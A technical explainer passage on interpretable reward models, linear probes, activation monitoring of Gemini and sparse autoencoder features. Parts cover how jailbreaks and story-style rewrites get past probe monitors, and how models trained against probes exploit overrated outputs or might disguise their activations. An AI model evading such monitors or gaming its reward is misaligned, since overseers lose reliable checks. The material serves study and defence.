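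The ratings used to train ArmoRM came from eight datasets with different raters. About 200 people in the US rated one dataset, and GPT-4 rated another. Both include "helpfulness", but ArmoRM treats the two as separate attributes because the raters followed different instructions. An attribute's name therefore reflects how one group of raters, or one language model, interpreted the word.

To combine the attributes, Wang, Xiong and colleagues wanted safety to count for more on a dangerous request than on a maths problem. They trained a small neural network, the gate, to read the prompt's activations and return 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The reward is:

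R = g₁(x)r′₁ + g₂(x)r′₂ + … + g₁₉(x)r′₁₉

where r′ⱼ = rⱼ − λⱼ × verbosity

The subtraction is there because most attribute scores rose with verbosity. Each λⱼ is just large enough to remove that correlation on one reference dataset.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer. The reward model it was built on scored 83.6, and another with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Named attributes did not reduce accuracy here, although ArmoRM was also trained on extra ratings and preference data.

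No single list of weights describes this model, because the gate produces a new list for each prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, averages the 19 probes for a rough summary, but warns that treating any one direction as the reward would be misleading. The gate's weights also don't show the penalty on verbosity, which comes from the subtraction.

Even for one prompt, a large weight doesn't mean that an attribute decided the outcome. Suppose the gate gives safety a weight of 0.6 and helpfulness 0.4. Two answers both score 0.9 on safety, but one scores 0.8 on helpfulness and the other 0.3. Their total scores differ by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, all of it from helpfulness, even though safety has the larger weight.

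Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, therefore multiply the gate's weight by the difference in scores. They tested this on a similar reward model with 20 linear heads that were not named in advance. For each head, they collected the pairs of answers that seemed most typical of it and checked how often the head and the whole model preferred the same answer. The two agreed on 78% of pairs chosen by the gate's weight, 86% of those chosen by the difference in scores, and 93% of those chosen by the product. The product has a built-in advantage on this test, since a head that contributes most of the gap usually determines which answer wins. With all three selection methods, removing the head changed which answer the model preferred in only about 8% of pairs.

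### A concept bottleneck for rewards

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, criticise ArmoRM for its repeated attributes, uneven labels and lack of tests of individual attributes. Their model predicts ten concepts, including correctness, safety and readability, and also weights them according to the prompt. GPT-4o compared pairs of responses on every concept, so all ten have labels from the same source.

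Labelling every concept for every pair takes a lot of work, so the model selects the most informative labels to collect, much as questions were selected in the driving simulations described earlier. Concept accuracy rose faster with this method than with random selection. Selecting the concepts with the most variable predictions made little difference.

All the methods predicted preferences about equally well, but some predicted the concepts more accurately than others. This happened even though Laguna and colleagues had computed the preferences as a weighted sum of the concept labels. Preference accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that the concepts match their names. The experiment also can't show whether ten concepts are enough to capture what people want, because its preferences were computed from the concept labels. The model trains its concepts and weights jointly on soft scores,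 the conditions in which leakage is most likely.

### Probes that score rubric items

In these designs, each concept has its own output, so adding one means more training. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a single linear probe for every rubric item. They give a small language model the question, the response and the text of one criterion. The probe reads the activations at the last token and returns the probability pⱼ that the response meets the criterion. An explicit rubric supplies the weights:

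reward = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

GPT-4o provided the labels. A member of the research team made 600 of the same decisions without seeing GPT-4o's answers and agreed with it on 91%, weighted by importance. Agreement was lower on more subjective criteria such as clarity.

The table compares ways of getting a judgement from the same Qwen3 models on science questions. It reports macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally and has a maximum of 1.

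| Method | 1.7 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes "yes" or "no" | 0.443 | 0.609 |
| The same, after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels | 0.708 | 0.642 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.449 | 0.756 |
| Linear probe | 0.835 | 0.864 |

The fairest comparison is with the fine-tuned models, because the probe also learned from GPT-4o's labels. The probe still did much better than they did on this dataset, but on a second, more uniform one, the fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 90% to the probe's 88%. When the small model's written answers were wrong, it had usually judged a criterion met that the response only touched on. The probe transferred moderately well between subjects, scoring 0.718 on medical rubrics when trained on science, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medicine.

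Xie, Zhao and colleagues then used the probes as rewards in reinforcement learning. A model with 4 billion parameters started with a rubric score of 0.232 on 100 held-out science questions. Training with the 1.7-billion probe raised this to 0.643, and training with written verdicts from the 8-billion model raised it to 0.594. The confidence intervals overlap and there was only one training run per reward, so the probe may not be better. It was cheaper, with labels costing about $2.43, and it needed 2.3 hours of judging time instead of 25. Judging is only part of the work, so the whole run took about 9 hours instead of 11.

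The 8-billion probe was the most accurate but not the best reward. Training with it led to a score of only 0.506, apparently because it rated nearly every answer close to the maximum, so better answers earned little more reward than good ones.

People fix the rubric's weights in advance, so no head can learn to use leaked information, but the language model being trained still can. Because the reward uses probabilities, raising a criterion's score from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the reward even if the response meets the criterion no better than before. GPT-4o also graded the final answers, so a habit that it overrates could have raised both the reward and the test score.

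Two other checks suggest that the improvement was at least partly real. The trained model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. In a blind comparison on 100 questions, members of the research team preferred the trained model's answers 72 times and the original model's 6 times. Neither check compared the probe with the 8-billion-parameter grader.

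## What can be read from a linear probe on raw activations?

The probe that scored rubric items had a separate weight for each of a language model's activations. Even if such a probe is accurate, a person can learn almost nothing from any single activation's contribution and has to interpret the probe as a whole.

### Training a probe

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts that users send to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their simplest probe follows a common recipe:

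1. Collect prompts and label each one as an attack or as harmless.
2. Run the language model on each prompt and save the activations at every token from one layer, here a layer in the middle of the model.
3. Combine these into one vector per prompt, for example by averaging them (pooling).
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from this vector.
5. Use other labelled prompts to choose the score above which the probe raises an alarm.

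Training the probe doesn't change the language model. Some researchers use only the last token's activations instead of an average over all tokens, because the network can gather information from the whole text there. Researchers usually try several layers and pooling methods and keep the combination that works best on held-out data.

With averaging, the score of a text with n tokens is:

score = w·(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)/n + b = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ)/n + b

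Here hⱼ is the activation vector at token j. The score is therefore also the average of the tokens' own scores, plus the constant.

### Why the separate weights have no meaning

Suppose a network has only two activations, with values x = (1, 3) for some input, and a probe has the weights w = (2, 0). The score is 2, and all of it comes from the first activation. Now rotate both vectors by 45 degrees:

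| | Activations | Weights | Contributions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 3) | (2, 0) | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| Rotated | (−1.41, 2.83) | (1.41, 1.41) | −2 and +4 | 2 |

The score is the same, but the second activation now makes the largest contribution and the first counts against it. This works for any rotation matrix R, in any number of dimensions, because RᵀR is the identity matrix:

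(Rw)·(Rx) = wᵀRᵀRx = w·x

Rotating the toy reward's features would make them harder to understand, because each new feature would mix length with factual errors. The coordinates of a network's activations have no names to begin with, and the network would work equally well if they were rotated. In a transformer, each layer reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain that all this reading and writing goes through matrices, so one can rotate the residual stream and adjust the matrices to compensate without changing the function the network computes. They did this to a model with 200 million parameters, and its loss changed less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

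The equivalence is exact under two conditions. First, *ARO* (2026) notes that the same rotation must apply to every layer and to the matrices that read in and predict tokens. Second, the network's normalisation step must treat all directions alike. Elhage and colleagues changed this step in their model to do so, and the model performed as well as before.

Separately trained networks seem to end up with differently rotated coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different random seeds. Their coordinates differed by what looked like a random rotation. A dictionary of directions learned from one copy failed to reconstruct another copy's activations, but recovered most of their variance after the researchers rotated those activations. So the 700th activation in one copy has no particular connection to the 700th in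 another.

A probe's weights can be stable and still reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates. This differs from collinearity, where the data can't determine how to divide a weight between two features. Regularisation doesn't solve the problem. The L2 penalty is the same before and after a rotation, so it favours no coordinate system. The L1 penalty rises from 2 to 2.83 in the example, so it does favour the original coordinates, but only because the weights happen to line up with them. An L1 probe that keeps 20 of a thousand activations has fewer weights to read, but those 20 activations are no more likely to have a meaning.

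### When single coordinates stand out

The rotation argument applies to the residual stream. Inside a layer, the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and rotating the numbers first would change the result, so individual coordinates could be meaningful there. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) mentions another exception, which is that normalisation steps scale each coordinate of the residual stream by its own learned factor.

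Some coordinates also stand out in practice, contrary to the argument. In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In Elhage and colleagues' model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among its 1,280 coordinates. When the researchers passed information between layers through randomly rotated coordinates, the outliers disappeared from the residual stream and the model learned just as well, so they evidently weren't necessary.

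Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam was the cause, because this usual training algorithm adjusts the step size separately for each parameter and so depends on the coordinate system. A follow-up on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this. It reproduced the outliers in a model with 12 million parameters and found no special coordinates after replacing Adam with plain gradient descent. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but had differently rotated attention weights. The two models in each pair stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam.

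Outliers matter for probes because a small weight on a very large activation can still contribute a lot to the output. These experiments explain why the outliers line up with single coordinates, but they don't show that any of those coordinates represents something a person could name.

### What a person can still read

Rotating a probe's weights and the activations together changes the individual weights but not the score, so the score can be read as a single feature named after the property labeled in the training data. ArmoRM uses its 19 probes this way and does not rely on their individual weights. Rotation also preserves the angle between two probes' weight vectors, so researchers can check whether the probes for "honest" and "confident" point in nearly the same direction.

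The probe's name still needs checking, because the probe may have learned something that only correlates with the label. One way to check is to run the probe on a large collection of texts and read the tokens with the highest scores. If a probe for cyberattacks scores highest on ordinary programming terms, it has probably learned the wrong thing. With average pooling, each token's share of the total score is exact and doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. These shares can still mislead, because a token's activations also carry information about earlier tokens, so a high score on a full stop may reflect the sentence before it.

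Researchers can also find a direction without fitting a classifier, by subtracting the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive ones:

direction = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

This difference of means shows how the activations change when the property is present, while a fitted probe shows which combination of activations best predicts the property and may include directions that only cancel noise. With two classes, the difference of means is proportional to the covariance between each activation and the label, so it points in the same direction as a least-squares probe after the covariance correction described earlier. Its individual entries aren't meaningful either, because rotating the activations rotates the vector and changes its entries.

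In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) consider the difference of means better suited than directions from trained classifiers to classes of very different sizes. Its main weakness is that a few extreme examples can shift a class's average and turn the direction away from the one typical examples would give. It also ignores correlated noise, which makes it a less accurate classifier when that noise is strong.

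### What a successful probe proves

If a probe predicts a property well, the activations contain enough information to work the property out, but the network may not represent the property itself. For example, if the activations only identify each word, a probe could still memorise that "dog" is usually a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to predict 45 part-of-speech labels from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task by randomly assigning one of the same 45 labels to each word in the vocabulary and using that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can solve the control task only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

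| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, with restricted weights | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |

The neural network was barely better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at memorising. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although they can also memorise a lot, reaching 71% accuracy on random labels. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, at 31.4. The first layer's accuracy may be higher because its activations make individual words easier to identify.

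*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this reasoning. Its probing method reached 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its result on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective method in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other tests. The control labels are random, but each depends only on the word, so activations that represent words clearly make the control task easier. Low selectivity may therefore partly reflect the activations, not just the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes only that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe used the intended property or spurious features.

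Researchers can design a control task to test whether a probe relies on a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them in elsewhere. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state comes. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 main probes beat their controls, and position alone can't explain the average AUC gaps of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other.

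### Does the network use what the probe finds?

Even a selective probe may detect information that the network never uses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing the information and checking whether the network got worse at its own task. To remove a probe's direction w from an activation vector h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

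In the two-activation example, this turns (1, 3) into (0, 3), and the probe's score becomes 0. Another probe might still find the property in a different direction, so Elazar and colleagues kept training probes and removing their directions until no new probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Removing any direction can damage a network, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

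One study examined six grammatical and semantic properties in BERT, a model that predicts words, by removing information about each property and measuring the effect on BERT's predictions. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word starts a phrase, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. But removing this information slightly raised BERT's word prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing information about where phrases end had a similar effect. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, but apparently not after the layer where they were removed. When the word to be predicted was hidden from BERT, as it mostly is in training, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by about a point, a little more than random removal did.

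Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt the model. Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but the phrase boundary result alone shows that a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the property.

The removal method was crude, taking away more than 700 directions for some properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated three of the tests, and in two of them, removing the same number of random directions did more damage than removing the grammatical information. They also tried removing the difference of means for each label, which takes away at most 45 directions. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words after each removal, compared with 94.1% before any removal.

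| Information removed | Elazar and colleagues: property / random | Difference of means: property / random |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 7.1% / 12.3% | 79.5% / 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 12.3% / 56.5% | 65.4% / 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | 61.9% / 89.7% | 86.9% / 94.1% |

BERT seems to use all three properties, since random removal now does almost no harm. But most of the original drop for grammatical relations came from damage to other information. LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear probe could use, gave similar results. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't have the data to repeat the tests on phrase boundaries, so their work doesn't show whether that finding would hold with the better methods.

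A company can monitor for cyberattacks with a probe that reliably detects them, even if the language model doesn't use the information the probe reads. Whether the model uses that information matters when someone wants to explain the model's behaviour, or expects that changing the activations along the probe's direction will change that behaviour.

### Probes that monitor Gemini

Kramár and colleagues chose probes mainly because they cost little to run. Having a second language model check every request can double the expense, while a probe reuses activations that the first model already computes. However, probes trained on short prompts often failed on other kinds of prompts. The table compares two linear probes with the probe selected for further tests and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to classify the same requests.

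| Classifier | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed jailbreaks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 8.63% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 2.04% |

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The weighted error covers nine test sets and counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed jailbreaks, because real jailbreaks are rare. A probe can therefore have a moderate weighted error even if it misses nearly every jailbreak hidden in a long prompt.

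That failure follows from the formula for average pooling. If four tokens have scores that add up to 4, their average is 1. Adding 96 harmless tokens that score 0 lowers the average to 0.04. Kramár and colleagues' long prompts could contain around a million tokens. Taking the highest moving average prevents this dilution, but then one suspicious passage anywhere can raise a false alarm.

The selected probe is no longer linear in the activations. A small neural network first transforms each token's activations. The probe then computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest as its score. A person can still find out which ten tokens produced the score, but no single direction describes what the probe detects. A similar probe trained directly on long prompts also worked, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but training it took 22 times as much compute.

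The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. A system combining the two accepted the probe's score when it was clearly high or low and sent the remaining requests, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error than either alone, though the uncertainty was large. Google has since used this work to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

A determined attacker could get past any of these classifiers. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

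### Training a model against its probes

In monitoring, the attackers have to find the probe's mistakes themselves. If a probe supplies the reward, training searches for those mistakes automatically.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false statements, often called hallucinations. They had Gemma answer questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the claims with a web search, and the researchers trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations. The system works as follows:

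1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer.
2. Another estimates the probability that each claim is false.
3. For a suspicious claim, Gemma decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
4. A third probe scores retractions, and a fourth scores corrections.

These probes, too, weight tokens by their content, so they are not plain linear probes. The training reward was the score from step 4 multiplied by two grades, one for legibility and one for staying on topic, which the original Gemma gave in words. A response that reads badly therefore gets little reward even if the probe rates it highly.

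The complete system reduced false claims by 58% when the probes chose the best of 32 responses to each suspicious claim. Ten of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections while Gemma was still writing the answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Without these insertions the reduction was 31%, about the same as untrained Gemma achieved with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. Much of the benefit therefore came from using the probes as monitors.

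The probes caught only 56% of the false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

The probes' main advantage was again cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, compared with $3,800 with the probes. The probes were also almost 15 percentage points better than Gemma's written judgements at choosing among 256 responses. That comparison favours the probes, because only they had been trained on Gemini's verdicts.

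Gemma's answers contained about 63 factual claims each both before and after training, so fewer claims don't explain the drop in errors. Most scores on general tests hardly changed. But the same Gemini-based procedure produced the training labels and graded the final answers, so the grading could share the probes' errors. The researchers checked many labels by hand to reduce this risk. In rare cases, repeated corrections made the rest of an answer degenerate.

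### Why the probe reads a frozen model

Prasad and colleagues' reward probes read the activations of the original, frozen Gemma, not those of the model being trained. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) adopted this design to train a model that writes exercises for other models, called solvers. An exercise is useful if the solver gets it right in one, two or three out of eight attempts. Running the solver eight times for every exercise is slow, so a probe predicts the result from the activations of a frozen copy of the writer.

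If the probe read the writer's own activations, the reward could rise in two ways:

reward = w·h(exercise, writer's parameters) + b

If the probe reads the writer's own activations, the reward can rise because the writer produces better exercises or because its parameters change so that the same exercises score higher. If the probe reads a frozen copy's activations, they depend only on the text, so the reward can rise only if the text changes. The frozen model doesn't have to be related to the writer. A probe on a frozen Qwen model also improved exercises written by Mistral 7B, raising the share of useful ones from 5.2% to 9.6%.

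On programming puzzles, training against the probe raised the share of useful exercises from 10.1% to 20.0%. Training with the real solver raised it only to 14.0% and needed more than twice as many solver attempts. On the harder task of planting bugs in real software, the best probe was linear. In a single training run, it raised the share of useful bugs from 9.8% to 19.6% in software that neither the probe nor the writer had trained on.

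Counting useful and useless exercises equally, these probes were right only 59% to 66% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A modest probe can evidently still be a helpful reward if it distinguishes among the texts the model writes, so Wolf and colleagues also measured how much the reward varied across the untrained writer's exercises. On maths and programming, the gains followed this variation more closely than they followed the probes' accuracy. This fits the earlier rubric experiment, where the most accurate probe was not the best reward.

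Freezing the model doesn't stop the writer from exploiting texts that the probe overrates. On the programming puzzles, the most common topic, sorting, rose from 32% to 74% of exercises. Wolf and colleagues then trained two probes and used the lower score, so that an exercise had to satisfy both. A single topic still made up 69% of exercises, and the share of useful exercises fell to 17.3%. In a small test, they also added overrated exercises to the training data as negative examples, which kept most of the gains without the same loss of variety.

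Prasad and colleagues found some evidence that their model hadn't learned to disguise its activations. After training, they ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations, and the responses selected were about as good as those selected using the frozen model's. They warn that longer training might change this. Continuing to use the same probe as a monitor after training against it would also be riskier, since a model that has learned to score well on the probe may no longer show the signs it was meant to detect.

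## How does a sparse dictionary turn activations into named features, and how reliable are the names?

The individual weights of a probe on raw activations have no meaning, because the coordinates they multiply are arbitrary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that gives the probe different features by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a fixed direction and a strength that is zero on most inputs. A language model can look at the texts on which a latent is active and give it a name, such as "apologies". If the names are right, a person can read the probe as a list of named contributions, much like the toy reward's errors and word counts.

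### Why single neurons have several meanings

The rotation argument doesn't apply to neurons, the numbers inside a layer, so each neuron could stand for one concept, but few do. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

One likely cause is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A space with a thousand dimensions can hold only a thousand directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts occur at the same time.

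For example, a network with only two activations could represent three concepts:

apologies: (1, 0)
code: (−0.5, 0.87)
Korean: (−0.5, −0.87)

An apology of strength 2 gives the activations (2, 0). The first activation rises with apologies and falls with both code and Korean, so it has no single meaning, although each concept has its own direction.

Neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and individual neurons still responded to more than one feature. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron is on for one feature, the network predicts the next word perfectly for that feature and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.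 If it is on for two features, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features. This is why Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to build networks whose neurons each respond to one feature and instead looked for meaningful directions in a network after training.

### How an SAE finds the directions

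An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes a strength zᵢ for each latent, and the decoder multiplies each latent's direction fᵢ by its strength and adds the results:

zᵢ = ReLU(aᵢ·x + bᵢ)
x̂ = c + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₘfₘ

Here x is the activation vector, x̂ is its reconstruction, and aᵢ, bᵢ, c and fᵢ are learned. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The directions fᵢ usually have length 1. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths:

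loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

In the toy network, suppose the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder and the constants are zero. For the activations (2, 0), the three products are 2, −1 and −1, so the strengths are 2, 0 and 0. These strengths reconstruct the activations perfectly, but so do strengths of 3, 1 and 1, because the extra parts cancel. The penalty is 2λ in the first case and 5λ in the second, so training favours the first, which is correct.

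The toy dictionary makes mistakes when two concepts occur together. If an apology and code both have strength 2, the activations are (1, 1.73). The encoder returns 1 for each concept instead of 2, so the reconstruction is half as long as the original activation vector. Directions overlap less in a large network, but such errors still occur.

The penalty in the formula is the L1 penalty from regularised regression, applied to the strengths. It also shrinks the strengths of the correct latents. In the toy network, the best strength for the apology is 2 − λ/2. A TopK SAE avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest latents for each token. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets any strength below it to zero and leaves higher ones unchanged. Its training penalises the number of active latents.

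Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues mainly studied one with 4,096 latents for 512 neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

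### How latents get their labels

Nobody can label millions of latents by hand. Instead, researchers run the network on a large collection of texts, collect the passages on which a latent is most active, and have a language model describe what they have in common. Another call to a language model then tests the description. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three such tests:

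- In simulation, the model predicts the latent's strength at each token from the label, and the score is the correlation with the real strengths. This is expensive.
- In detection, the model picks out the passages on which the latent is active.
- In fuzzing, the model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the latent.

Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a label fits a passage, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the highlighted text). It rated about a thousand activations for each of four latents, which the researchers chose because they were easy to interpret. One latent's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. All four labels fitted strong activations better than weak ones.

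These ratings cover only passages on which the latent is active. A label can also fail because the latent is inactive on texts that match the label, which Templeton and colleagues say they found harder to measure. Detection includes inactive passages, but if researchers choose them at random, few will contain a rare concept. The label "apologies" could therefore get a high score even if the latent is inactive on half of all apologies.

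*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used GPT-4o to label the latents that best predicted the answers in a range of classification tasks, and some labels did not match what the latents responded to. Other latents seemed unrelated to the task they predicted. One latent responded to the English phrase "living room" but not to French, so the label "living rooms" would be too broad.

### Reading a probe through the dictionary

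Suppose someone already has a linear probe with weights w and constant b, and an SAE for the same layer. Let e be the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, x − x̂. Then:

x = c + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₘfₘ + e

Putting this into the probe's formula gives:

w·x + b = (w·c + b) + z₁(w·f₁) + z₂(w·f₂) + … + zₘ(w·fₘ) + w·e

Each latent now contributes its strength zᵢ, which is the feature's value, times its weight w·fᵢ. Rotating the activations, the probe and the dictionary together leaves every contribution unchanged, so these weights avoid the problem that makes the original ones unreadable. The split also works for a reward head, which is linear in the activations too, and for a probe that averages over tokens, provided each latent's strength is averaged the same way. It is not exact for probes with a nonlinear step, such as those Google selected for Gemini.

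The last term, w·e, is the part of the score that the dictionary missed. Take the toy text with an apology and code, where the activations are (1, 1.73), and a probe for apologies with weights (2, 0) and no constant:

| Part | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologies | 1 | 2 | +2 |
| Code | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Korean | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Missed by the dictionary | | | +1 |
| **Score** | | | **2** |

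In this example, the part of the score that the dictionary misses is half the size of the score itself. An SAE is trained to reduce the total reconstruction error, not the error along the probe's direction, so even a dictionary that explains most of the variance could miss what a particular probe relies on. A list of the named contributions should therefore include the missed part.

In the table, code gets a weight of −1 even though the probe points exactly along the direction for apologies. This weight comes from the overlap between the two directions, not from the probe learning to treat code as evidence against an apology. Overlaps are smaller in real networks, but there are many more latents, so a small contribution from an unexpected latent is weak evidence that the probe's training data linked the latent's concept to the label.

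### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often divides a concept among several latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) studied SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B and found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". This splitting is fairly harmless, because a person can find both latents and add their contributions.

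Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated it with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, just as the word "short" always comes with the property "starts with S". The latent for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 took on a direction that combined both.

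The sparsity penalty explains this. Suppose the two features have directions at right angles and both have strength 1. With one latent for each, the word "short" incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions needs a strength of only 1.41 to reconstruct the same activations, so the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly either way, but the solution with the lower penalty leaves the "starts with S" latent at zero on a word that starts with S.

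The same thing happened in Gemma, where one latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and its maximum is 1). This latent was inactive on "short", although a linear probe on the raw activations classified the word correctly. A second latent, which responds to forms of the word "short", was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the first latent's was, but its activation was about five times the first latent's usual strength. It would therefore add about as much to the probe's score as the first latent usually does, but that contribution would be labeled "short" instead of "starts with S".

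Chanin and colleagues also checked whether Gemma used this information. They asked it for the first letter of each word while setting one latent at a time to zero. On "short", zeroing the latent for that word made the answer far worse than zeroing any other latent. After they removed the probe's direction from that latent, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

Every SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of published ones, and no single latent matched the probe's F1 score averaged over the letters. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. First letters are an unusually clean test because anyone can check the answer. For a concept such as deception, nobody has a full list of the cases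 a latent should catch.

One proposed remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which divides the dictionary into nested groups of latents. Each group, from the smallest up to the whole dictionary, has to reconstruct the activations on its own. Suppose the smallest group contains "starts with S" but not "short". On the word "short", that group's squared error is 2 if its latent is off and 1 if it is on, so training now pushes that latent to stay on. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports less absorption with this design, but slightly worse reconstruction. The design cannot prevent absorption between two latents in the same group. If two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out.

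### Different seeds, different latents

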